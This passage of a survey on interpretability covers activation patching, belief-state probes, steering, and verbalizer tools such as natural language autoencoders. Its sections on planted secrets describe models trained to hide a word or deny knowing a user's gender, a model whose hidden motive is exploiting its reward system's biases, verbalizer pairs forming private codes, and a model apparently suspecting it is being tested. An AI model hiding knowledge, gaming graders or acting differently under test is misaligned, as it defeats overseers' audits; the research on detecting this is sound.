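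To check whether the circuit could already work after one example, Wessel used activation patching, which copies chosen activations from one run into another. The donor run had ten ABA examples followed by "cloud spoon". The target run had only the last of those examples, followed by the same two words. Wessel replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads in the target run with those from the donor run and let the rest of the network compute as usual. Wessel patched the abstraction heads at the third word of the example both runs shared, and the induction and retrieval heads at the end of the prompt.

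| Condition in Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy on ABA |
|---|---|
| One example | 17% |
| One example, retrieval heads patched | 67% |
| One example, all three stages patched | 88% |
| Ten examples | 99% |
| No examples | 1% |
| No examples, induction and retrieval heads patched | 56% |

The rise in accuracy from 17% to 88% may not come from transferring the rule alone, because retrieval heads carry the word to be copied and patching them may transfer the donor's answer itself. Wessel argues that transferring only the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, but an incomplete transfer of the answer could also have produced a lower figure.

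Patching only the induction heads, from a donor that shares no words with the target, gives better evidence. The donor's answer is useless in the target run, so only its pattern can help. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83%, exactly as much as a donor with the same words did. In Gemma, the donor with different words gave about 69% of the gain from a donor with the same words, so Gemma's heads seem to carry some information about particular words too.

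The 1% accuracy without examples is unsurprising, because "cloud spoon" could continue in many ways. The transplanted activations determined which rule the model followed. Given the same two words, it output "cloud" after patching from an ABA donor and "spoon" after patching from an ABB donor. Patching the same number of heads from outside the circuit left accuracy on ABA below 1%.

Wessel also extracted a function vector for each rule and added it to prompts without examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%, while a random vector of the same size left it at 0.5%. With the function vector added, accuracy on ABA was only 13% when the retrieval heads were switched off. It was 65% when the induction heads were switched off, and accuracy on ABB did not fall. So the vector largely replaces the output of the induction stage but still depends on the retrieval heads to turn the pattern into a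 word. This illustrates what Todd and colleagues mean by triggering a procedure. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get the full effect, which took the model well outside its normal operation.

Wessel concludes that examples strengthen the signal in a circuit that already exists in the weights. If so, a model with low accuracy after one example may still have the means to follow the rule. But the same weights can carry out both ABA and ABB, so a model can have the circuit without having settled on one rule. The task is also simple, since the answer is always a word the model has just read.

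### Finding the hidden states of a process

All of these experiments began with a rule the researchers already had in mind. Another method is to derive mathematically what any good predictor of some data must track, then look for it in the activations. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this method on sequences of letters generated by hidden processes.

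One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. It resembles the finite-state grammars used in experiments with people, except that it moves between states by chance and any letter can appear at any time. State 1 usually produces A, state 2 B, and state 3 C. An observer who sees only the letters cannot be sure of the current state, so the best predictor keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

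Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then sees an A. The process produces an A and ends up in state 1 with probability 0.765 if it was in state 1, and 0.0425 if it was in state 2 or 3. Using these figures and the corresponding ones for the other states:

P(A, then state 1) = (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425) / 3 = 0.2833

P(A, then state 2) = (0.00375 + 0.0675 + 0.00375) / 3 = 0.025

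P(A, then state 3) = (0.00375 + 0.00375 + 0.0675) / 3 = 0.025

The total, 0.3333, is the probability of seeing an A. Dividing each figure by this total gives the new belief state, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Repeating the calculation gives the beliefs after two letters:

| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
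| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state is a point inside a triangle. Plotting the belief states for all possible sequences produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it the hidden states. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream. The plotted predictions formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and collapsed when they randomly reassigned the belief states to different sequences.

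A belief state is closer to judgement knowledge than to structural knowledge, since it concerns where the process is after one particular sequence. The structural knowledge is in how the probabilities change with each letter. A model that has the right belief after every new sequence must be using something with the same effect as those transition probabilities, at least for the kinds of sequences tested.

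### What the fractal leaves unproved

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state exactly, so a transformer that represented only its next-letter predictions would produce the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore tested a second process, in which different belief states can lead to the same prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states much better than they matched distances between next-letter predictions. R², the share of the variation accounted for, was 0.95 for belief states and 0.31 for next-letter predictions.

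However, they did not change the activations, and acknowledge that they did not test whether the model uses its belief states to do Bayesian updates. The fractal could be readable from the activations without affecting the model's output.

Belief states might also be readable from a model that has learned nothing. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), a probe read them from an untrained transformer about as well as from a trained one. Even random weights mix information about recent letters into the activations, and a probe given only the last four letters estimated the beliefs at least as accurately. This explanation doesn't fit Shai's transformer well, because the fractal appeared only after training, but other studies of belief states need an untrained model as one of their probe controls.

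*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tried to separate recognising a hidden state from knowing how states follow one another. Its main model was trained on text shaped by eight hidden states arranged in a ring. Beliefs could also be read fairly well from a control model that had seen the same states equally often, because the current state is easy to recognise after enough text. The main model's R² was only about 0.08 higher. The paper attributes this small difference to knowing the order of the states, which suggests that a good reading of beliefs can mostly reflect judgement knowledge.

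### Changing a model's beliefs

Later studies added the missing interventions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced a small transformer's belief states with those from a different sequence. The model's predictions then fit the other sequence almost as well as its normal predictions fit the original one. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) shifted a model's activations along the direction that represented a belief, and the model's predictions changed by the amount Bayes's rule requires. These experiments are strong evidence of structural knowledge because they tested how a belief affects predictions as well as whether it is present.

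Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, moved from small transformers to six pretrained open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, without training them further. They put 20,000 letters from a hidden process into the prompt and examined the activations over the last 5,000, after the models' predictions had stopped improving. They used 40 processes and designed 30 of them, so those 30 are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

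Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For Mess3, the belief states again contained no more information than the predictions, and the activations showed no extra information either. The researchers then changed only the part of the activation that the probe had identified. Inserting the correct belief state left predictions about as good as usual, but inserting an unrelated one made them much worse. The models therefore seem to use this part of the activation when predicting.

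Balcells and colleagues also found that activations in the middle of the network often contained enough information to make better predictions than the model's final output. A model's behaviour can therefore reflect less information about a process than its activations contain, even when the task doesn't require the model to interpret a question or answer in words.

### Readable states that do not affect the output

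In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether directions that probes can read also influence the model's output, and how this changes during training. Xun used Pythia, a family of open models released with copies from many stages of training, and compared six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages each.

For each task, Xun trained a probe and then pushed the activation h along the probe's direction w, a process called steering:

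h → h + λw

Here λ sets the strength of the push. Xun compared the effect with pushes of the same size in random directions:

z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

In every model, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 of training onward. But the effect of steering was indistinguishable from that of a random push (z between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four of the other five, all early in training, steering pushed the output the wrong way. It helped significantly only once, in the largest model at step 8,000.

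Xun describes internal states as becoming readable before they become causal. The results are better evidence that the states become readable than that they become causal, because steering had no reliable effect in most of the models, even at the end of training. One positive result among 48 tests could easily be chance. A follow-up with two sizes of another model family, OLMo 2, found a weaker version of the same pattern.

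A different experiment on Pythia had more success with steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that assigned a task to each of several names, followed by distracting words, and asked for one person's task. When the model answered wrongly, the researchers pushed its activation away from that answer and towards another. In one condition, a probe chose the new answer. In the other, the researchers supplied the correct one. The table shows how many wrong answers were repaired in the model with 1.4 billion parameters:

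| Training step | Wrong answers | Repaired with the probe's choice | Repaired with the correct answer | Repaired with a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |

By step 8,000, researchers could already steer most of the wrong answers through the activations if they supplied the right target. The later improvement when the probe chose the target may therefore come from a better probe, not from a change in how the model uses its activations. In this case, the readable information and the means of steering both developed during training, with no clear sign that steering became possible only after the information was readable.

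The two studies used different tasks, and Xun added a steering vector of fixed length, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha scaled theirs to half the length of the activation. The effect of steering may also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one layer disappeared within a few layers, but steering over a range of layers changed the model's behaviour. Xun's result is strong evidence that a good probe does not guarantee effective steering, but weaker evidence that the model ignores the information the probe reads.

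Probes can be poor for steering partly because they look for directions that predict a property, including directions that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the greatest downstream effect. These probes detected concepts almost as well as unrestricted ones and were much better for steering. The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), inserting a belief about a user's preferences in layers 18 to 25 changed a model's recommendations. Higher layers still contained a readable belief, but changing it there did not change the recommendations, perhaps because earlier layers had already determined them.

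### Does a vector that triggers a rule show what the rule is?

A function vector is good evidence that the model has some structural knowledge, because one vector can produce correct answers for many new inputs, as we would expect if those inputs share a mechanism. But the vector contains only part of that knowledge. Wessel's vector was almost useless without the retrieval heads, and an antonym vector would do nothing in a network that had not learned any antonyms.

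A researcher who has the vector can apply it to different inputs and see how the model's outputs change, but still has to work out what rule the vector represents. In these experiments, the researchers already knew the rule because they had written the examples.

The vector itself sometimes provides clues to the rule. Hendel and colleagues converted task vectors into lists of likely words, much as the logit lens does. The list for "previous letter" included "alphabet" and "preceding", neither of which had appeared in the prompt, but also "unknown" and "bill". The list for naming capitals included "capital" and "Paris", which would fit the task of naming a capital's country equally well. Todd and colleagues likewise found that the words they could read from a function vector were not enough to reconstruct it.

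Recovering an unknown rule that a model learned in fine-tuning is harder still. A researcher could have the model label some strings, put the labeled strings in a prompt, and extract a function vector. But that vector might represent a rule the model inferred from the labels in the prompt, rather than the process in its weights that produced them. If the vector made a copy of the model without the fine-tuning give the same labels as the fine-tuned model to new strings, including strings on which rival rules disagree, it would at least capture the same decision rule.

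The researcher could then inject the vector into a prompt that asks the model to describe the task. A correct description would show that the state controlling the labels can also inform the model's description. If the labels were correct but the description was wrong, the model might have a rule it could use but not state. But the vector could also have disrupted the description by pushing the model to output a label.

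## Tools that translate activations into words, tested on planted secrets

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of words, which leaves out how the words are related. A verbalizer is a language model trained to take another model's activation as input and describe it in sentences, which can express those relations.

A verbalizer can produce a plausible false account as easily as any other language model. Researchers have therefore tested verbalizers mostly on models they had planted secrets in, so they could check the descriptions against a known answer.

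### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Nobody has a collection of correct descriptions of activations to train a verbalizer on. The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, gets around this with a round trip through three copies of one model:

1. The target model reads ordinary text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer and one position. Training leaves this copy unchanged.
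2. The verbalizer receives h and writes a short description of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and computes a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to make ĥ closer to h.

The error is the squared distance between the two vectors:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to a small reconstruction error.

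The two copies could achieve a low error by using a code instead of readable English. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Anthropic took two precautions against this. It first trained both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. It then used a penalty to keep the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had learned from those summaries. These steps keep the descriptions readable, but they also make the verbalizer start out as a text summariser.

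Anthropic measures the result by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions / average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If the reconstructions have an average error of 30 and guessing the mean gives an error of 100, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. A few fragments of English can therefore preserve much of what distinguishes one activation from another, at least in the single layer that each autoencoder reads.

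In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had finished the first line of a couplet, and the description of its activation mentioned ending the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the activation, the model ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence of a plan than the description alone, because it tests the description against what the model does next.

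### Asking questions about an activation

Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in 2025. An activation oracle is a kind of verbalizer that takes an activation and a question about it. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as what the topic or sentiment of a text is, and on tasks that involve recovering the text itself. An auditor can ask an oracle a specific question, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation.

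However, the auditor has to think of the right question. To find the cat rule, they might need to ask whether digits matter. The oracle may also be unreliable on questions unlike those it was trained on, and it cannot be trained on answers about rules nobody has found. An autoencoder does not need such answers, so it could in principle describe something the auditor had not suspected.

### Planting a secret

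A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden property. The name comes from biology, where researchers study organisms such as fruit flies in place of harder ones.

Anthropic tested a natural language autoencoder on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd behaviours, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. A single hidden motivation was behind these behaviours, which was to exploit biases in the system that scored the model's answers during training. An auditor using the autoencoder identified this motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that had planted it. Without the autoencoder, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model. The improvement is encouraging because a single motivation that accounts for many behaviours resembles a decision rule, but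 the auditor still failed in most attempts.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted three simpler kinds of secret:

| Secret | What the model does with it |
|---|---|
| A word, such as "moon" | Gives hints about the word but never says it |
| The user's gender | Adapts its advice to a man or a woman but denies knowing which the user is |
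| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows the instruction but will not reveal what it is |

The training data never stated the secret word or the user's gender, so the models had to infer them, much as Plunkett's models inferred the weights behind a set of choices. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as untrained ones that were given it in the prompt, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the trained models had learned it.

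A smaller model then acted as the auditor, guessing the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool. When the exchange contained a direct question about the secret, the most successful methods changed the context in which the secret-keeping model produced its text, without using activations. With these methods, the auditor identified the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. They were less effective for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

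Tools that read activations also helped with gender and the encoded instruction, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, and its activations may then not contain the secret. The tools did better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret to answer.

Their first draft reported much better results for activation tools on the secret word. They traced this to the training data, which was almost entirely conversations about the word and so biased the model's activations towards it. For the final version, they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat. Planted secrets can therefore be easier to find than what a model picks up in ordinary training.

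### Searching a library of activations

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) asked whether trained tools find anything that a search for similar activations would miss. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, along with the text around each activation. An AI agent retrieves the stored activations most similar to a new one and looks for a common theme in their texts. It can then subtract that theme from the new activation and search again for another.

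They compared HARP with an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a few features from a large dictionary. A person or another model has to label those features afterwards. The test used 20 models with secret words and two that had learned the user's gender, all based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Secret word | User's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 80% | 91% |
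| HARP | 73% | 94% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 51% | 72% |

The scores for secret words count related guesses, such as "music" for "song", as correct. They also come from prompts that asked for a hint, so the model had good reason to use the word. Random guessing would get the user's gender right half the time.

HARP made only one search for each secret word, so most of the oracle's success on this task requires only identifying which texts produce similar activations. A search may also be less easily misled by a text's topic. In a separate test, the tools had to distinguish text that contained a concept from text on a related topic that avoided it, such as code that handles data but never mentions the JSON format. HARP's AUC was 0.86 and the oracle's was 0.76. When unrelated texts were included, the oracle's AUC rose to 0.88, which suggests it relied partly on the general topic.

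Secret words suit this kind of search because many documents are about moons or ships. Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge that HARP cannot find a conjunction of conditions if no single direction in the activations represents it. The cat rule, which requires both a word and a digit, could be such a conjunction.

### Withheld knowledge and knowledge a model cannot state

The secret-keeping models learned to withhold something that they could state, and under some conditions did state. Uncovering their secrets therefore does not show that a verbalizer can recover a rule that a model cannot state. A model that hints at the word "moon" without saying it probably represents the moon in much the same way as a model that discusses it openly. A rule that a model cannot state may have no such representation.

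The planted secrets are also simple. Knowing that the model believes "the user is a woman" can help explain many answers, but not how the model turns that fact into advice. Of these secrets, the motivation in Anthropic's audit comes closest to structural knowledge, and auditors found it much less often than they found planted words or the user's gender.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

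A verbalizer might describe an activation correctly without learning anything specific to the target model. It could recover the target's input text, or something close to it, and answer from its own general knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using factual questions, such as what a country's currency is. They used two earlier verbalization methods. LIT, a forerunner of the activation oracle, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without any special training. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

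With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the control both answered 64% of the questions correctly. With Ministral 8B, the control scored 68% and LIT 61%. Patchscopes did much worse in both cases. The researchers also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model that answered from the rebuilt text did at least as well as LIT on four of the six question types. Good scores on such questions therefore cannot show that a verbalizer has privileged access to the target.

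They then taught target models facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods. When the facts fitted what the names suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that the names gave no clue, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the possible answers were invented, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

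That zero is limited evidence against the verbalizers, because the activations may have contained little information about the answers. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers to each question, a probe found the right one only 18 to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment is stronger evidence against them. Li and colleagues taught the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, and LIT still answered up to 45% of one type of question correctly. Those answers must have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

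#### One text, three secrets

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide a good reply for natural language autoencoders in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and translated their activations with an autoencoder trained only on the original model.

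At tokens that were identical for all three copies, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text and the verbalizer's general knowledge were the same for every copy, so neither could produce this difference. The target's activations must have supplied the word, although the rest of a description could still come from the verbalizer.

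A related method describes only what fine-tuning has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same prompt and gave the difference to the verbalizer. This recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models before they generated any text.

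An autoencoder trained on whole activations might misinterpret a difference between them, so they also tested it on word analogies. In the best-known example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give something close to "queen". Across many such analogies, the descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never the subtracted one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the method to models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. It beat a baseline without access to activations but not the best existing methods for comparing models. Subtraction is still attractive for studying a rule learned in fine-tuning because it removes much of what both models represent about the prompt.

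### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even when a description depends on the target's activation, it may misstate what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies an activation and a part that explains its role. Suppose a verbalizer describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false without increasing the reconstruction error.

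The same could happen with the cat rule. The explanation "The string contains '4' and 'cat', and the label is True because it mentions an animal" might identify the activation very well but give the wrong rule. Details of the particular string are likely to help the reconstructor rebuild the activation more than a correct account of the rule would. This makes the method better suited to judgement knowledge than to structural knowledge.

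Anthropic's researchers tested part of this by removing individual claims from descriptions. Removing true claims increased reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but the results were noisy. The rate of invented details stayed about the same during training. The researchers removed only claims about the text, so the test does not cover claims about the model's processing.

#### Changing one claim at a time

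Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well the reconstructor distinguishes true descriptions of an activation from false ones. The reconstructor produced an activation from each of two descriptions, and the test selected the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation. When the alternative described a different conversation, the test selected the right description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the original in one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the test selected the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47 to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance, so the result could be due to chance.

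Making one claim false also increased the reconstructor's error less than a light, harmless paraphrase did, by an average of 0.06 degrees compared with 1.78. This shows that the training objective barely penalizes the verbalizer for getting a single claim wrong. The experiment does not measure how often the original descriptions are false, because Denamganaï assumed they were true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, carried out a similar audit on 1,517 specific claims about web text:

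grounding of a claim = score of the description − score with that claim changed

On a scale where 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect reconstruction, whole descriptions scored 0.84, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because when Dingeto applied a similar test to topics that the activations were known to contain, it detected only 28% of them. Still, the score seems to reflect the general subject of a text much more than its details.

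Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they can also develop a private code, in which a false phrase helps to rebuild the activation. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs with small models and artificial texts. Using an independently trained reconstructor reduced the share of coded claims that affected the score from 53–89% to 8–23%. Dingeto and Denamganaï also both studied a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, and Denamganaï found little sign of such a code in it. When an outside model reworded the autoencoder's descriptions, the reconstruction moved only about 2% of the distance to a different activation's description. Anthropic's penalty on unusual wording may have helped prevent a private code.

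Dingeto proposes training the target model to keep chosen information easy for a probe to read. In a small Pythia model, new probes then detected the chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a new verbalizer stated them correctly less than half the time. Developers could use the probe to check the verbalizer, but they would have to choose the information in advance, so the method would not help them find a rule they had not thought of.

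### Testing for knowledge the model does not report

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing went beyond secrets that researchers have trained a model to keep, and asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. These facts could help a model predict text, but it may not have been trained to report them.

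The researchers tried 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than from the original text. This result is much closer to showing knowledge that a model cannot state, although a wording they did not try might have worked better.

The result does not fully answer Li's criticism. The verbalizer had received a lot of extra training, including on summaries written by a stronger model, and might have become better than Qwen at inferring such facts from the text it recovered. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that Qwen missed. A copy of Qwen given comparable training on text, without activations, would be a useful control. Even without this problem, a description that correctly identified an author as Japanese would give the model's judgement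 about the text, not the rules the model used to reach it.

#### Finding the cause of an answer

In another test, the researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct options marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they repeated the question without the mark to find out whether the mark was to blame. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's description alone whether the mark had caused the error.

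This is a fairer test of an explanation, because it concerns what the model would have done with a different input. Scores rose early in training, but further training and changes to the method did not improve them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would respond to other inputs. They also cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model. This is a serious difficulty for eliciting decision rules, because a rule implies many predictions of this kind.

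They also had Qwen answer maths problems immediately, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method. The score rose early in training and later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Plausibility is also a weak standard, because a plausible method may not be the one the model used. "Carry the one" would have been a plausible description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, but the model didn't add them that way.

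#### Improving the autoencoder

Bazzani and Mossing let the verbalizer read 28 layers instead of one and gave it a summary of earlier activations. Near the end of training, they also rewarded it for accurate claims. Together, these changes improved most scores and made its claims about the text more accurate. When they applied the accuracy reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong.

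The judge that assigned the reward could check claims about the text and what was likely to come next. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which it could not check. The improvement therefore leaves Šekrst and Geld's objection largely unanswered. To address it, they recommend reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and testing the explanations with interventions like the one that replaced "rabbit" with "mouse".

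### Adapters that make a model describe its own behaviour

Researchers can also train the model itself to report what it has learned. They often do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added while the model's original weights stay fixed. They train an introspection adapter on many model organisms with known behaviours, then attach it to a new model in the hope that this model will also report its own behaviour.

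Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter's success varied widely between models. It always succeeded with a model that added French phrases to its English replies, but never with one that switched entirely to French after a rare marker. When it failed completely, almost every answer confidently described some other behaviour.

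They proposed training a separate adapter for each model. It uses the model's fine-tuning data to find a direction for the new behaviour:

behaviour direction = average activation on fine-tuning prompts − average activation on ordinary prompts

They record these activations just before the model begins its reply. The adapter learns to keep the direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also encourages the model to describe the behaviour, such as answering in French, in English instead of performing it.

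They tested both approaches on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour:

| Average result | Introspection adapter | Adapter trained for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report in five attempts | 39% | 66% |
| Answers describing a wrong behaviour | 59% | 29% |

The new adapter might have learned only to summarise the fine-tuning data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters on five stages of the model that switches to French. The fine-tuning data was the same each time, but the adapters succeeded on at most 8% of questions before the model had acquired the behaviour and on more than half afterwards. The prompts in that data were in English, and the activations came from before the French replies, so the direction was very unlikely to point to French until the model had learned to switch.

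Some reports also went beyond the examples. A model trained only to give false answers to trivia questions had begun to give false answers more widely, and 420 of its 500 reports described a general tendency to do so. An AI judge produced that count. Across three such models, independent raters agreed with the judge on only about 30% of the reports it had classed as general.

A report could count as correct without mentioning what triggered the behaviour. For example, "I switch to French" counted even though the rule was to switch only after the marker. The reports therefore often give the action but omit the condition, which is an essential part of a decision rule. As with other models trained to report on themselves, a correct report also does not show that the model could have given it before the training.

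### How far developers rely on verbalizers

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in a sample of ordinary use.

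To check these readings, the researchers made the tests more realistic and steered the model towards or away from suspecting that it was being tested. The readings changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but point out that it might represent artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested. In such cases there is no planted answer to show which interpretation is right.

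Other findings are easier to confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers confirmed this hypothesis when it led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

The compute they need also limits how widely developers can use these tools, because an autoencoder generates a paragraph for every activation it reads. Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of four datasets, auditors could read only the 5% of positions that looked most promising from the layout of the conversation and still get about 96% of the success rate from reading every position.

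Because descriptions can contain invented details, Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many of them and tries to confirm important findings by other methods. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, but that its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

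## Testing whether a model holds the rule or only judges the cases

Even if a verbalizer correctly reported every verdict a model reached, it might not reveal which rule produced them. Researchers can narrow down the possible rules by training models on examples that fit two rules equally well, then testing the models on cases where the two rules give different verdicts.

### Two rules for forming a question

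Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied 79 small transformers that had learned to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. English does this by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary was also the auxiliary of the main clause, so two different rules gave the same question. New sentences separated the rules by placing a clause with its own auxiliary before the main one:

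| | Training kind | New kind |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | My dog does like the ravens that do dance. | My dog who doesn't sing does dance. |
| Move the first auxiliary | Does my dog like the ravens that do dance? | Doesn't my dog who sing does dance? |
| Move the main-clause auxiliary | Does my dog like the ravens that do dance? | Does my dog who doesn't sing dance? |

All 79 models scored perfectly on new sentences of the kind they were trained on. On a different kind of sentence, they split into two groups, one favouring the main-clause auxiliary and the other the first auxiliary, so the first test had missed a difference in their structural knowledge. The models shared one design and differed essentially only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the order of the training sentences.

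### Two rules for matching brackets

The same team trained 270 even smaller classifiers to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other also requires proper nesting, which means that, counting from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. All the training strings either passed both rules, like "(()())", or failed both, like "((()((". The test strings passed only the counting rule. One example is "())(()", whose third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

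Every classifier got at least 99% right on new strings of the kind it was trained on. On the test strings, 66 accepted everything, as the counting rule predicts. Only three rejected everything, as the nesting rule predicts, though another 25 rejected at least 90%. Many of the rest followed neither rule cleanly. In some cases, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data moved the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

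Eighteen single-layer classifiers accepted the test strings that began with "(" and rejected the others. They cannot have used this rule on the training strings, because they would have accepted about half of the bad ones. Li and colleagues suspect that a mechanism from early in training survived, and that the classifiers learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, no single simple rule describes everything these classifiers do, and a request for "the rule" would have no short correct answer.

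### Predicting the rule from inside the model

Li and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which rule a model would follow by looking only at how it processed examples like those in training. In the bracket classifiers, they looked for attention heads that, at the end of the string, separated the positions that violate nesting from the rest. Of the two- and three-layer classifiers with such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings. Of the classifiers that rejected most of the test strings, 68% had such a head.

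The presence of a head gave an AUC of 0.85 on classifiers not used to fit the predictor. The classifier's size and training settings alone gave a higher AUC, 0.95, but that advantage depended on the predictor having seen other classifiers with the same settings. On new combinations of depth and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small), the settings did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54, while the heads still gave 0.73.

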